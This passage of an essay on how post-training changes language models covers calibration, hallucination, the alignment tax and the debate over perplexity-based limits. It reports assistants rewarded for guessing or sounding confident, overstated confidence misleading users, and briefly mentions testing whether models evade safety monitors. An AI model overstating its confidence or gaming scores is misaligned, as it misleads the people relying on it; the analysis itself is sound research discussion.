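Someone who thinks that post-training changes only the standard for judging a network can explain higher perplexity fairly easily, since an assistant doesn't need to match the frequencies of web text. The same defence works for much of the evidence on token probabilities. An assistant that has to answer with one letter should always pick the one most likely to be right, so its probabilities show what it will do rather than how sure it is.

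If a model puts all its probability on the letter it chooses, its ECE equals its error rate. The tuned Gemma 3 models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests behave almost exactly this way. In the chat format, the smaller model had an error rate of 42% and an ECE of 42 points, and the larger one had an error rate of 26% and an ECE of 25 points. In these cases ECE mostly measures how much probability the model puts on its chosen letter.

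The defence fails for confidence stated in words, because the assistant's own standard applies to what it tells people. Suppose a nurse looks up drug doses and double-checks any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If an assistant is right 70% of the time and says so, she checks its answers, but if it claims to be 95% sure, she doesn't, and three doses in ten are wrong. She has good reason to complain about its overconfidence, even though she doesn't care how well it predicts web pages.

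This makes calibration the hardest case for anyone who says only the standard has changed. The base models were well calibrated in their token probabilities and in the spread of their repeated answers, which ordinary users never see. Their stated percentages were already off by 39 points on average, so tuning didn't take a reliable measure of confidence away from users. But it did make the stated percentages worse, and it damaged information that an assistant could have used to report its confidence honestly.

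### Why a calibrated predictor states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem that seems to count in favour of miscalibration. It concerns *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements, about arbitrary facts that no rule could predict. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should assign some probability to sentences like this, because people write them, but nearly all the new ones it could generate would be false.

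Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements about who ate what for lunch, and 200 of them state a fact that appears only once. Pick one statement at random and hide it. There is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't contain its fact. It follows that about 20% of *future* lunch statements will also report facts missing from the training set. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.)

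A model calibrated to the text must therefore devote about 20% of its own lunch statements to facts it hasn't seen. It has no means of telling which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% will be false. The model could avoid errors by repeating only facts from its training set, but those would then make up 100% of its lunch statements, compared with 80% in real text, and it would be miscalibrated by 20 points. In simplified form, the theorem is

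hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − small corrections

By this formula, a model that hallucinated only 5% of the time in the example would have to be miscalibrated by about 15 points.

The theorem's main condition is that nothing in the training data makes some unseen statements much more believable than others. This doesn't hold for arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer. The bound is also close to zero for facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published papers, so it can't explain why models invent references. *Innovation* (2026) adds that without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, the bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually rules nothing out. The bound gives only a minimum, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to turn it into an exact formula, but the coefficients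 varied too much between models and datasets.

Calibration in this theorem means that statements with a given meaning come up in the model's output about as often as in the text, whether or not they are true. If people who write about birthdays usually state a date, an assistant that says "I don't know" when asked for an obscure person's birthday is miscalibrated in this sense, even though it is right about the limits of its knowledge. The theorem therefore gives an honest assistant a good reason to depart from the text, but no reason to overstate its confidence.

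Kalai and Vempala reprint GPT-4's calibration curves as an example of post-training that reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. They note that the curves show calibration on a multiple-choice test, which is not the kind of calibration their theorem concerns. The theorem therefore does not imply that GPT-4 had to be miscalibrated on the test.

### Tests that reward guessing

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but they argue that it often leaves the model guessing because developers rely on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

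Under this scoring, a model that is 30% sure of an answer gains an average of 0.3 points by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that says when it is unsure. They propose changing the scoring of the main tests, since adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. For instance, if a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only for a model that was more than 75% sure.

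Preference tuning may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work which found that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers are correct. An assistant can therefore be rewarded for sounding sure, even if its users would be better off knowing that it is uncertain.

### Repairing calibration after tuning

The simplest way to improve calibration is to divide the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above one makes the probabilities less extreme. As *SupportCal* (2026) notes, this never changes which answer scores highest, so it can reduce overconfidence without affecting accuracy. Developers normally need questions with known answers to choose the constant, but *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the base model's confidence as a guide instead.

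*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also corrects a model's probabilities without known answers. In three of its comparisons, the tuned models were about five points more accurate than their base models but had an ECE 10 to 23 points higher. The correction improved the tuned models' calibration by every measure the researchers tried. But adjusting probabilities doesn't by itself change what an assistant tells its users.

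Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended the weights of base models with those of their tuned versions, which needs no further training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the ECE of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models was 2 to 7 points before tuning and 33 to 66 points after. Tuning raised accuracy in three models and lowered it in four. On GPQA, a difficult science test, tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from about 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy.

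Some blends were both more accurate and better calibrated than the tuned model. A blend of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, weighted 70% towards the tuned version, scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its expected calibration error was 6.5 points, compared with 32.0 for the tuned version. For the larger Gemma models, the best blend's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was more than four points higher than the tuned model's.

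Blending restored calibration only partly. As Hu and colleagues moved the weights back towards the base model, calibration improved, but the models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. The results show that a model can be accurate on exams without being overconfident. They don't settle whether it can also follow instructions without being overconfident, because a straight blend brings back many of the base model's behaviours at once.

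Training can also reward calibration directly. Suppose a model's answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *c*. Give it one point if it is right, and subtract the squared gap between *c* and the outcome, as in the Brier score. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, and negative otherwise. The first term grows with *p*, so the model still earns the most reward on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward therefore favours both accurate answers and accurate confidence. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward does not depend on *c*, the stated confidence, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

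Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) objected in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that stated confidence is unstable, because a model trained to report it gave different figures when the same answer was worded differently. Their method, CSR, instead draws eight answers to each question and compares their meanings. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing, so that agreement becomes a sign of being right. A right-or-wrong reward gives every wrong answer zero, even if the model has learnt to repeat the same mistake every time.

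They trained three models on questions from HotpotQA and tested them on that set and three others. The table shows the average ECE in percentage points. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt are earlier methods that reward accurate stated confidence, so their ECE is based on the confidence the model states, while the ECE for the other methods is based on how much repeated answers agree.

| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | Rewarding Doubt | CSR |
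|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.3 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 19.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen | 25.9 | 25.8 | 19.9 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Mistral | 20.1 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 13.3 | 13.0 |

CSR gave the lowest average calibration error for all three models and mostly kept their accuracy. On HotpotQA, Llama answered 27.0% of questions correctly after CSR, compared with 30.8% after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 18.8% before either kind of training. Rewarding Doubt nearly matched CSR's calibration for Mistral, but Mistral's accuracy on one set of web-search questions fell from 37.5% to 17.6%.

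CSR helps a program that can sample several answers and compare them. A user who receives one answer may still get a confident mistake, unless the program passes on a warning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after they reason, which addresses the difficulty that chain-of-thought creates. It had lower ECE than the strongest methods that give only one confidence on all four tests for a model with 7 billion weights, and on three of the four for one with 30 billion.

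Together with the algebra, these experiments suggest that an assistant can be both accurate and well calibrated. The conflict that Kalai and Vempala proved is between accuracy and matching the text, and it would remain even for an assistant that was perfectly honest about its doubts. However, most of the experiments use multiple choice, mathematics or short factual answers. For longer writing, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to define a model's confidence or the correctness of its answer.

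## What makes a good assistant, and how far prediction measures it

A perfectly calibrated assistant could still ignore what people ask, or help them hurt someone. The word "assistant" implies only that it helps, so developers have had to write down what else they expect. Their requirements don't include predicting text, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers track their progress by how well their base models predict text.

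### What developers ask of an assistant

The best-known description of a good assistant comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do what it was asked, and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one doesn't insult people or discriminate against them, and it refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

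These requirements can conflict, as when someone asks for help with the bomb, so a developer also has to decide which comes first. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The version it published in October 2026 lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. A user's instructions are normally the best evidence of what the user wants, and OpenAI expects its models to use judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation.

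Neither description includes matching the frequencies in a body of text. Honesty comes closest, because it includes judging one's own uncertainty accurately, but that accuracy depends on how often the assistant's claims are true, not on how often people write them.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the first large test of a network against something like this standard. About 40 contractors compared answers from the tuned model, InstructGPT, with answers from the base model, GPT-3, on prompts mostly from OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT's answers even when it was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer about 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's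 prompt included worked examples.

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including two that required answering questions about a passage, one of French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag, which involves picking the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Ouyang and colleagues tried to reverse the losses by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this sharply lowered the reward and did not fully restore the reading scores. Mixing ordinary pretraining steps into the reinforcement learning worked better, because the network was still trained on prediction while it was tuned to the raters' preferences. The losses shrank on every test, the tuned model overtook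 GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and the contractors liked its answers as much as before. These results fit the algebra of preference tuning, in which the penalty does little to protect predictions of other text.

Ouyang and colleagues used the term *alignment tax* for the performance a model loses on other tasks when it is trained to behave as people want. The loss is measured against the base model's score on tests of general ability, which isn't the predictor's standard and is not quite the assistant's standard either. If the model gets worse at translation, it is less useful to a customer who wants a French letter translated, so that part of the tax is a loss by the assistant's standard. A rise in perplexity on Wikipedia matters only to someone who wanted Wikipedia predicted. Researchers now use the phrase for both kinds of loss, and Liu used it for lost variety. The tax can also be negative, as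 it was on average for exam accuracy in the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) try to measure and reduce the alignment tax. They define general capability as a model's average score on a set of tests, and forgetting as the drop in that average after preference tuning. Alignment quality is the share of held-out answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. They aim to choose training examples that maximise the gain in alignment quality minus the forgetting.

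They suspected that some training pairs do more damage than others. If the starting model already strongly favours the preferred answer, training on the pair teaches it little but still changes its weights. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, training has to overturn something deeply learnt. The safest pairs should therefore be those whose two answers the model finds about equally probable per token.

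Pairs whose answers differ greatly in length carry another risk. DPO, the method they used, widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers in total log probability. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the log probability of every token in both answers by 0.01 adds 3 to the first total and 1 to the second. This widens the gap by 2, though the model has learnt nothing about which answer is better.

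To test the first idea, Kim and colleagues sorted the training pairs into groups by risk and tuned on each group separately. The table shows results for four groups, in percentage points. The last column applies their formula.

| Group of training pairs | General ability lost | Alignment gained | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 3.09 |
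| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.50 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 2.49 |

The first and fourth groups produced the same gain in alignment, but the fourth reduced general ability ten times as much. Among the groups sorted by length, two produced equal gains of 3.20 points but losses of 0.38 and 1.35. So the alignment tax can vary for the same gain in alignment, and much of it may come from careless choice of data.

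The formula also reflects a choice of values. It gives a point of exam performance the same weight as a point of agreement with raters, which makes the third group best. Someone who thought general ability twice as important would prefer the first group, by 3.17 to 2.98. The differences are small enough that repeating the experiment might reorder the groups, but no experiment could determine how much weight each measure should have.

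### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI has remained interested in prediction, even if tuning makes a network somewhat worse at it and users don't mind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways to harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and published the company's own figures on 22 November. Developers could agree not to exceed limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

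OpenAI reports log loss, which it calls log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

These figures measure base models before post-training, even when they are listed under the name of an assistant such as o3. They therefore can't show whether post-training made any of OpenAI's networks worse at prediction, as it did with the open models that Li and colleagues tested. They are evidence about whether a better predictor makes a better starting point for an assistant.

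The test uses text from OpenAI's own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model of that name, quotes OpenAI staff explaining that they use this code because they know it isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it. They joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

Small differences in log loss add up over a long text. GPT-4.5 had a log loss of about 0.876 and GPT-4o about 0.903, a gap of 0.027 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens of code, the gap comes to 27 nats, so GPT-4.5 gave the passage about 500 billion times the probability that GPT-4o did.

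Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Cotra welcomed the publication of the data and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

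Critics doubted that the numbers were comparable over time. One complaint was that recent models have had more training on code, so a test on code would favor them. Another was that loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If an old model splits a passage into six tokens and a new one splits it into five, and each has a total loss of 6 nats, the old model's loss is 1.0 nats per token and the new one's is 1.2, though they predicted the passage equally well. OpenAI's GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this.

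### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection was to using it as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. (Kaplan was one of Askell's co-authors in 2021.)

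His main evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. It uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the pattern of scores, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research organisation, Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

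| Model | Log loss of the base model | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all fall between 0.902 and 0.904 on the loss scale, but their capability scores span 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140 on capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the OpenAI models in the table but scored 12 points below o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

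The equal losses are less surprising than they look. OpenAI made its reasoning models by giving existing base models more reinforcement learning. If GPT-4o and o1 share a base model, their losses agree because the same network was underneath both, and the 15.5 points between them are a measure of what later training added. (For o3 this is less certain. Epoch AI thinks it may have been built on a newer model, GPT-4.1.)

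o3 had a weaker base model than GPT-4.5 but far more reinforcement learning, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is a fairer test, because neither had reasoning training. GPT-4.5, the better predictor, scored 137 points to GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 was the later model, so improvements in ordinary post-training may account for part of the difference. Even so, Kaplan's figures suggest that prediction contributes a good deal and that later training can contribute more.

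Kaplan concludes, in a remark that Faisal quotes, that how well a base model predicts, as measured by its loss, usually indicates the minimum level of ability it can support but not the maximum. Nobody knows the maximum until developers run out of ways to improve post-training.

Instead of a single limit on loss, he wants developers to score capability after post-training, test whether a model can evade the monitors meant to catch unsafe behaviour, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. The evasion test is needed because a capability index covers only part of the standard for judging an assistant. A score of 149 is good evidence that o3 can solve hard problems, but not that it will be honest about the ones it can't solve or refuse to help with a crime.

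### How much progress comes after pretraining

OpenAI's base models, except the larger GPT-4.5, hardly improved at prediction for nearly three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses. He infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Someone judging OpenAI by perplexity in those years would have missed most of that progress.

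Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tries to express the effect of reasoning training in terms of computing power. It estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a difficult science test. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a similar estimate and also helps to explain GPT-4.5's modest score. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. The new reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, and OpenAI couldn't readily expand post-training to match a base model as large as GPT-4.5. Its score shows what a strong predictor could do with little reasoning training, and more of that training might have taken it well past 137.

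Researchers can separate the two influences in more cases by using open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November), Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the log loss of each one's base model on text written after its training data ended, and corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts an assistant's capability score from its release date and its base model's log loss.

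The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. When two models had base models with equal log loss, one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress would have continued at about 52% of its pace even if base models had stopped getting better at prediction. The results changed little whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or a miscellaneous collection, which weakens the complaint that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its chart.

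The 52% doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because release date stands in for everything besides measured log loss that improved over those 18 months. That includes how long models reason before they answer and anything newer pretraining data teaches without changing loss on the test texts. The formula's high accuracy doesn't show that loss alone predicts capability well, because the formula also uses release date.

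### Means, part or proxy

Predicting text well does not seem to be part of good assistance. If it were, an assistant would be worse merely for predicting text badly, even if its answers stayed just as good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to words that ordinary text contains. Yet it could still be extremely capable, and most of its users would notice nothing worse than some odd phrasing.

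Some people want prediction itself, such as a programmer whose editor suggests the next line of code or a survey designer who needs lifelike respondents. Better predictions help them more. But the model has to predict the programmer's own code or the respondents' answers, and its loss on OpenAI's code is at most indirect evidence of how well it predicts either.

The case for prediction as a *means* to a good assistant is stronger. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as giving it access to that knowledge. On this account, an assistant benefits from what the network had to learn to reach a low log loss. This fits GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o and the recovery of InstructGPT's test scores when its developers mixed pretraining into fine-tuning.

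Post-training may raise a network's log loss while leaving most of its knowledge in place, so a low loss before tuning can help an assistant even though the assistant itself no longer predicts text well. That would explain why perplexity is a useful guide to the quality of base models but an unreliable one for tuned models, as *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* found for specialist terms. It would also make Pachocki's interest in lower loss consistent with the willingness of OpenAI's post-training teams to let it rise again.

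Loss is the best proxy for assistant quality when everything after pretraining stays the same. A laboratory that tunes two base models in the same way can reasonably expect the better predictor to become the better assistant. The proxy is much weaker across several years or between companies with different methods. Loss also doesn't predict which abilities will appear. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss. overfeed.news reports OpenAI's observation that written-out reasoning does not lower perplexity, though such reasoning is behind much of the recent progress on hard problems.

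Using the proxy as a limit would make it even less reliable. Larsen and colleagues worry that a company could deliberately keep its measured perplexity high by using subtler versions of the missing Z, splitting text in unusual ways, or training for something other than the next token. Honest changes of method could have the same effect, so an auditor might struggle to decide what counts as cheating. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and capabilities could jump if the limit later lapsed or the methods leaked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes a similar worry to Anthropic, along with the concern that laboratories would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The limit might then produce assistants that solve more problems but are less honest or less safe.

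Pachocki had himself acknowledged several difficulties, including that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support a limit as part of a wider agreement, with a reasonable third party judging compliance, because even a partial slowdown would give more time. Their preferred version would also restrict progress in training methods.

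Ivanov estimates that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models, and even less sure that it would hold under such a limit, because companies would then move all their pre-training effort into post-training.

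## Is it a loss, a gain or a change of kind?

Experiments show that tuning makes a network worse at predicting most text and more useful to most people. Whether the network has become worse, better or a different kind of thing also depends on premises that no experiment can supply. Writing the arguments out in steps makes these premises easier to find.

### The argument for a loss

1. The tuned network is a language model.
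2. A language model is good to the extent that it predicts text.
3. The tuned network predicts text less well than its base model.
4. So the tuned network is a worse language model than its base model.

The evidence supports the claim that prediction gets worse, at least for most text, though how much worse depends on the tuning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, pretrained small networks on web pages, tuned them to imitate different sets of examples, and measured their log loss on fresh web pages. A network with 1 billion weights had a perplexity of about 18 after tuning on general instructions and about 25 after tuning on science questions.

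The argument looks sound only because "language model" can mean either a type of design or a model *of* language, and a reader can switch between these meanings partway through. The tuned network has the design, but only a model of language has to be accurate, and anyone making the argument has to show that the tuned network is still a model of language.

The same format can serve opposite purposes, so it isn't enough for a defender to point out that the network modelled language before tuning and still gives every token a probability. A surveyor's drawing of a house is wrong if it leaves out a window, whereas builders are wrong if they leave out a window that the architect drew. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A base model's probabilities are like the survey, since they are supposed to match text that already exists. When a tuned network gives answer A a probability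 of 98.8%, the figure is more like the architect's plan, because it determines what the network will write.

### The argument for a gain

1. Developers wanted prediction only as a means to useful answers.
2. The tuned network's answers are more useful.
3. People who want something only as a means lose nothing by having less of it, provided they get more of what they wanted it for.
4. So tuning improved the network.

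The claim about developers fits companies that sell assistants but is too strong as history. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text to find out how predictable English is. Some social scientists now use base models to imitate survey respondents, and for them prediction is close to the goal itself. The claim about usefulness is also limited, because the raters who preferred InstructGPT were judging responses to requests that mostly came from OpenAI's customers.

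Even if a base model is only a means, it can be worth keeping because someone may need it again. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, describe how their company, Pageshift Entertainment, trained a network to write novels. They started from a base model so that their training would have less assistant behaviour to overwrite. For them, an assistant's better answers did not make up for the changes that tuning had made to the network.

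The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that tuning improved the network for people who wanted answers, which even someone who thinks tuning caused a loss can accept.

### The argument for a change of kind

1. An artifact's purpose and use settle what kind of thing it is.
2. Tuning gives the network a new purpose and a new use.
3. So tuning turns a predictor into an assistant.
4. Failing the standard of a kind that a thing has left is not a defect.
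5. So the tuned network's poor prediction is not a defect.

Purpose and use matter, but so does ability. A company can't turn a base model into an assistant by calling it one, just as an inventor can't make a spade out of wet paper.

Tuning clearly changes how people use a network, but it less clearly changes the network's purpose, because a laboratory may have intended to make an assistant from the start. In that case the base model was an unfinished assistant, much as dough is unfinished bread, and losing some of its abilities in tuning would not count as a defect in the assistant. This would support the argument that tuning is a gain, with no change of kind.

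A network that becomes an assistant may still be a predictor, just as a cobbler who becomes a father is still a cobbler. To say that the network has changed kind is to assume otherwise. Even if it is no longer a predictor, it may have to meet some of the same standards. Calibration is the clearest example, because an honest assistant needs it too.

### Vinegar, ploughshares and the Underground

A very high probability on one answer is a fault in a predictor of varied text but a merit in an assistant that people rely on for that answer. Similarly, acetic acid spoils wine but is wanted in vinegar, which forms when bacteria convert the wine's alcohol into that acid. European Union rules allow most red wine only about 1.2 grams of acetic acid per litre, and require at least 60 grams of acid per litre in wine vinegar.

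However, a tuned network may still predict text quite well, whereas good vinegar is useless as wine. The larger tuned Llama 2 model guessed the last word of a passage correctly almost as often as its base model did. A badly tuned network could be poor by both standards, like a liquid with 10 grams of acid per litre, which is terrible wine and not yet vinegar.

Fine-tuning a base model into an assistant is like beating a sword into a ploughshare, an image from Isaiah. The change is deliberate, the smith reuses good steel as a developer reuses what a network has learnt, and nobody would call the ploughshare a poor sword. But the smith uses up the sword, whereas a developer can copy the base weights before tuning them. The steel would also have made an equally good ploughshare if it had never been a sword, while an assistant depends heavily on what the network learnt as a predictor.

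The London Underground diagram is different because it arguably never stopped being a map. Early maps showed the lines roughly where they ran. In the version published in 1933, the draughtsman Harry Beck straightened the lines, enlarged the crowded centre and spaced the stations more evenly. Passengers can't tell from the diagram how far apart neighbouring stations are, though the distances range from about 260 metres to more than 6 kilometres. But Beck kept the order of the stations and the places to change trains, which passengers need to find a route.

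A map for passengers needs to be accurate only about what they use it for. A critic who thinks maps are good to the extent that they are accurate might call Beck's map worse because it is less accurate, but that critic would be wrong to demand accuracy about everything. The argument for a loss has the same form.

The tuned network is more like Beck's diagram than like vinegar or a ploughshare, because it keeps its predecessor's format and represents its subject less accurately partly to help its users. The comparison fails where a distortion has no use. Beck's diagram is readable because he ignored distance, and favouring the answers that raters like plays a similar part in tuning, but there is no sign that an assistant gives better advice because it predicts Wikipedia articles badly.

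Beck's diagram can also fail by its own standard. Visitors who trust it take the train from Leicester Square to Covent Garden, about 260 metres away, when walking would usually be quicker. An assistant that sounds sure when it is likely to be wrong misleads people in a similar way, and its usefulness elsewhere doesn't excuse that.

### Could a change of kind excuse any damage?

Suppose a disk error scrambles a tenth of a network's weights and it starts writing nonsense. Its owner then relabels it a generator of surreal poetry. If a new label were enough to change the standard for judging something, nothing would ever count as damaged.

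Judging a network as a different kind of thing excuses the loss of an ability only if two conditions hold. First, the network must do well as a kind of thing that people want for some reason other than excusing the damage. Second, its new purpose must not require the lost ability. The scrambled network fails the first condition unless readers want its verse. An assistant that predicts web pages poorly meets both conditions for most of its users.

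Some other effects of tuning are damage by the assistant's own standard, because they make the network worse at judging drafts, which is ordinary work for an assistant. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of networks with 7 billion weights through imitation and DPO, and had each version judge pairs of short stories. Training made the judges more easily swayed by a story's length and by the order in which the stories appeared. When asked which text was more creative, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order.

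A new purpose also doesn't justify a loss that the developer could have avoided. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues mixed 12% mathematics into the training text from about a third of the way through pretraining, then tuned the network on school mathematics problems. After tuning, this network had a log loss of 0.851 on the mathematics, compared with 0.942 for a network that had seen only web pages before tuning. Its loss on web pages was also lower, at 3.018 compared with 3.134. Part of the damage to general prediction was therefore unnecessary for learning mathematics.

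Finally, changing something into a different kind of thing can deprive someone of the original, even if the result has no defect. Someone who turns a neighbour's wine into excellent vinegar still owes the neighbour a bottle of wine. Whether fine-tuning causes such a loss depends on whether the base model remains available. The base version of Olmo 3 is public, so nobody has lost it. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) note in *Emulate or Estimate?* that developers of the leading models do not release base versions. Researchers who need a strong predictor may therefore be worse off, even if the assistants have no defect.

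### Belonging to both kinds

A sofa bed with a hard mattress has a defect, even if it is comfortable to sit on, because it is a bed as well as a sofa. Likewise, if a tuned network is a predictor as well as an assistant, its poor prediction is a defect, and the argument for a change of kind fails.

Whether to judge a network as a predictor depends more on whether people actually use it as one than on whether its format allows it. A network that outputs a probability for every token can be used as a predictor, just as a knife with a heavy handle can be used as a hammer, but that doesn't mean people use it that way.

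People use tuned models to forecast human behaviour. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the spread of people's answers in 20 collections of surveys and experiments. A model scored 100 for matching the real percentages and 0 for doing no better than giving every option an equal share. A tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored highest, with 40.8. But the researchers asked the tuned models to state the percentages in words, so these scores measure how well the models answer a question about statistics as assistants. Their next-token probabilities may still be a poor match for what people write.

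When a code editor uses a fine-tuned network to suggest the rest of a line, the programmer depends on the network's next-token probabilities. The same weights then serve as an assistant in a chat window and a predictor in the editor. If they predict the programmer's code badly, the programmer can fairly call that a defect. So the argument for a change of kind works for only some uses of a network.

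### Where the base model ends

The argument also depends on there being a point at which the network stops being a predictor, and current training methods make that point hard to find. Liu and colleagues define *midtraining* as a phase between pretraining and post-training in which developers mix general text with more specialised material, often including instructions and answers. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), developers can greatly reduce the imitation training needed later by including instructions as about 1% of the examples in this phase.

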